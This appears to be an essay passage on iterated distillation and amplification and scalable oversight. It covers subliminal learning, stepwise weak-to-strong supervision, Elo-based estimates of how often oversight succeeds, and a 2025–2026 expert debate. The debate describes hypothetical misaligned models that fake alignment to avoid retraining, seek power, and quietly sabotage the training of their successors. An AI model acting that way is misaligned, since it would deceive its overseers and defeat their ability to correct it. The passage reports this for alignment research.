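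Traits can also spread through data that has nothing to do with them. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They made a model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers, then trained another copy of the original model on those lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. Misalignment spread in the same way, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with bad associations.

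The effect depended on the teacher and the student starting from the same model, or nearly the same one. Cloud and colleagues proved why in a simple case. If both start with the same parameters, a small enough training step towards the teacher's output, on any subject, also moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's.

In IDA, the teacher and student normally start from the same model. H could read every answer in the training data and find nothing wrong, yet the student could still pick up a fault from the teacher. Starting each round from the original model would not prevent this, because the teacher began there too. But an aligned teacher should pass on its good traits the same way, including some that no training example shows. Subliminal learning therefore makes distillation more faithful to the teacher's values than the text alone would suggest, which helps the induction if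 the teacher is aligned and harms it otherwise.

### Supervising a stronger model in steps

OpenAI tested an early version of the stepwise idea in 2023, in the weak-label experiments that Leike later described. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, called it bootstrapping. They placed two models of intermediate size between the weakest and the strongest. The weakest model labelled data to train the next one up, which labelled data for the one after that, and so on to the strongest. On chess puzzles this worked considerably better than having the weakest model label data for the strongest directly, especially for the largest students. It helped only a little on language tasks in preliminary experiments, and not at all on predicting people's preferences. Burns and colleagues suggest that small steps help only when a large gap between supervisor and student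 is itself the problem, as it was in chess.

The students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes, agreeing with the weak labels more often than those labels were correct. Adding a training term that rewarded confidence in the student's own predictions reduced the copying. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, it also raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Recovering 100% would mean performing as well as a student trained on correct labels. Larger students copied their supervisors less than small ones did, but this may not last, because future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, including their errors.

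These tests measured accuracy, and none of the students was trying to deceive its supervisor. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, studied the adversarial case. They treated supervision as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger model, and worked out from the results of four such games how the chance of success depends on the gap in ability. In their stepwise scheme, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. For a total gap of 400 Elo points, they estimated these success rates:

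| Game | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players look for hidden enemies | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fall further as the gap grows. A simplified version of the calculation shows when smaller steps are worth taking. Suppose the overseer has a built-in advantage of b Elo points, for example because honest arguments are easier to defend. The chance that it succeeds against a model that is d points stronger is then

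p = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − b)/400))

If one failure ruins everything after it and the steps are independent, the chance of crossing a gap of 400 points is:

| Overseer's advantage, b | One step of 400 | Two steps of 200 | Four steps of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 | 91% | 94% | 93% |

An overseer with no advantage has only an even chance against a model as strong as itself, so each extra step only adds another chance to fail. When the overseer has a large advantage, dividing the capability gap into more steps helps, but only up to a point.

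In IDA, the overseer's advantage is supposed to come from amplification, in which a team of copies with a great deal of computation supervises a model that answers in one call. If the team gained much from this, the rates from Engels and colleagues would be too pessimistic for it, but there is no reason to expect equal gains in every game. For example, more copies would be of limited use against an obfuscated argument if none of them could find the flaw.

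### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Hubinger (2025), who works at Anthropic, argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that the hard part of the induction still lay ahead. Hubinger thought that most current models were pretty well aligned, but people could still read what those models did and check whether it was acceptable. Once a model's work becomes too complex for that, nobody can tell whether it behaved well, and developers lose the feedback they use to fix problems.

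He described three ways in which training could produce a misaligned model. At the start of 2024, he had estimated the chance that each would be catastrophic:

- Predicting text could create a misaligned model by itself. He had put this at 5–10% and lowered it to 1–5%, because larger models had continued to behave as predictors without goals of their own.
- Reinforcement learning could bring out a misaligned character that the model had learned from text. He had put this at 10–15%. Developers had seen it happen, but so far with characters that were easy to catch.
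- Training on long projects in the real world, such as running a company, could reward gathering money and power. He had put this at 20–25% and still considered it the most worrying.

A model of the third kind might pretend to share its developers' goals so that training wouldn't change its own. Hubinger therefore wanted methods that would work even if no one could check the result, a problem he called "one-shotting alignment". Developers would have to test such a method beforehand on models they had deliberately misaligned, where they would know the right answer.

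In a comment under the essay, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso replied that the evidence favoured the induction. He argued that an aligned model can help align the next one. Because the new model is less capable than its predecessor for most of its training, he reasoned, developers can give it good values early and maintain them as it improves. He offered Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus as the aligned starting point. For the repeated step, he cited a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which non-experts working with an unreliable AI assistant answered questions better than either could alone.

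Other commenters thought the experiment showed less. In one test, participants had five minutes to answer questions about a story that takes at least 15 to read, while the assistant had the full text. The assistant was better at finding the relevant passage, and the people were better at understanding it. Once models are better at everything, people may have little left to add. A follow-up found that on exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may have done well mainly by deferring to the assistant when they didn't know the answer. IDA instead depends on an overseer being able to supervise a more capable model by using more computation.

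Hubinger agreed that the induction was the main hope and had a reasonable chance of working, but he had two objections. Anthropic still relied heavily on people to catch problems, so nobody had yet seen the process run without their help. He also thought the gap in ability between successive models was growing, because the length of tasks models can complete was rising exponentially.

Another commenter questioned whether this makes the gap larger. Suppose one model succeeds at a one-hour task half the time, and the next model succeeds at a two-hour task half the time. If the two-hour task splits into two one-hour parts, the older model will complete both a quarter of the time. The same comparison holds for the next doubling, so the gap is constant on this measure. Hubinger answered that not every task splits this way, and that supervising a smarter system might be one that doesn't, so the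 disagreement is partly the old one about whether tasks can be decomposed.

He was more worried about sabotage. If developers use a misaligned model to help train its successor, the model can try to give the successor its own goals. It doesn't need to be able to seize power itself, because it can leave that to later models. The induction meant to preserve alignment would then preserve misalignment just as well. Garriga-Alonso expected such sabotage to show up in the model's written reasoning or internal workings. Hubinger thought some of it, such as reversing the sign of an experimental result, would need too little reasoning to leave a trace.

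Reports from alignment researchers in 2026 give the doubters some support. According to *Alignment is not solved*, a research team that spent much of 2025 on oversight of hard, fuzzy tasks made little progress and didn't really know why. Its best guess was that the fuzzy tasks it had labels for don't benefit from reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote for an Anthropic team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Distillation has to do better, because each new model will meet questions unlike any in its training.

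Christiano has become worried about how fast AI is improving. In the November 2026 interview with Patel, he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current course. He thought that if AI systems improved that quickly, people would quite likely be unable to control them at some point.

*Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving arguing about these questions on stage in August 2026. Yudkowsky said that current human institutions, or anything close to them, could not align a superintelligence. Irving, who had proposed the debate method with Christiano in 2018, signalled strong disagreement. He is now chief scientist of Resolution, which 80,000 Hours describes as a new organisation researching superintelligence alignment.

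Despite his disagreement, Irving doesn't trust the induction. He expects a "phase shift" when models pass human intelligence. Until then, people can usually tell whether a model's work is good and correct its mistakes, but afterward the models will increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors. Irving thinks the AI companies' combination of methods could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will.
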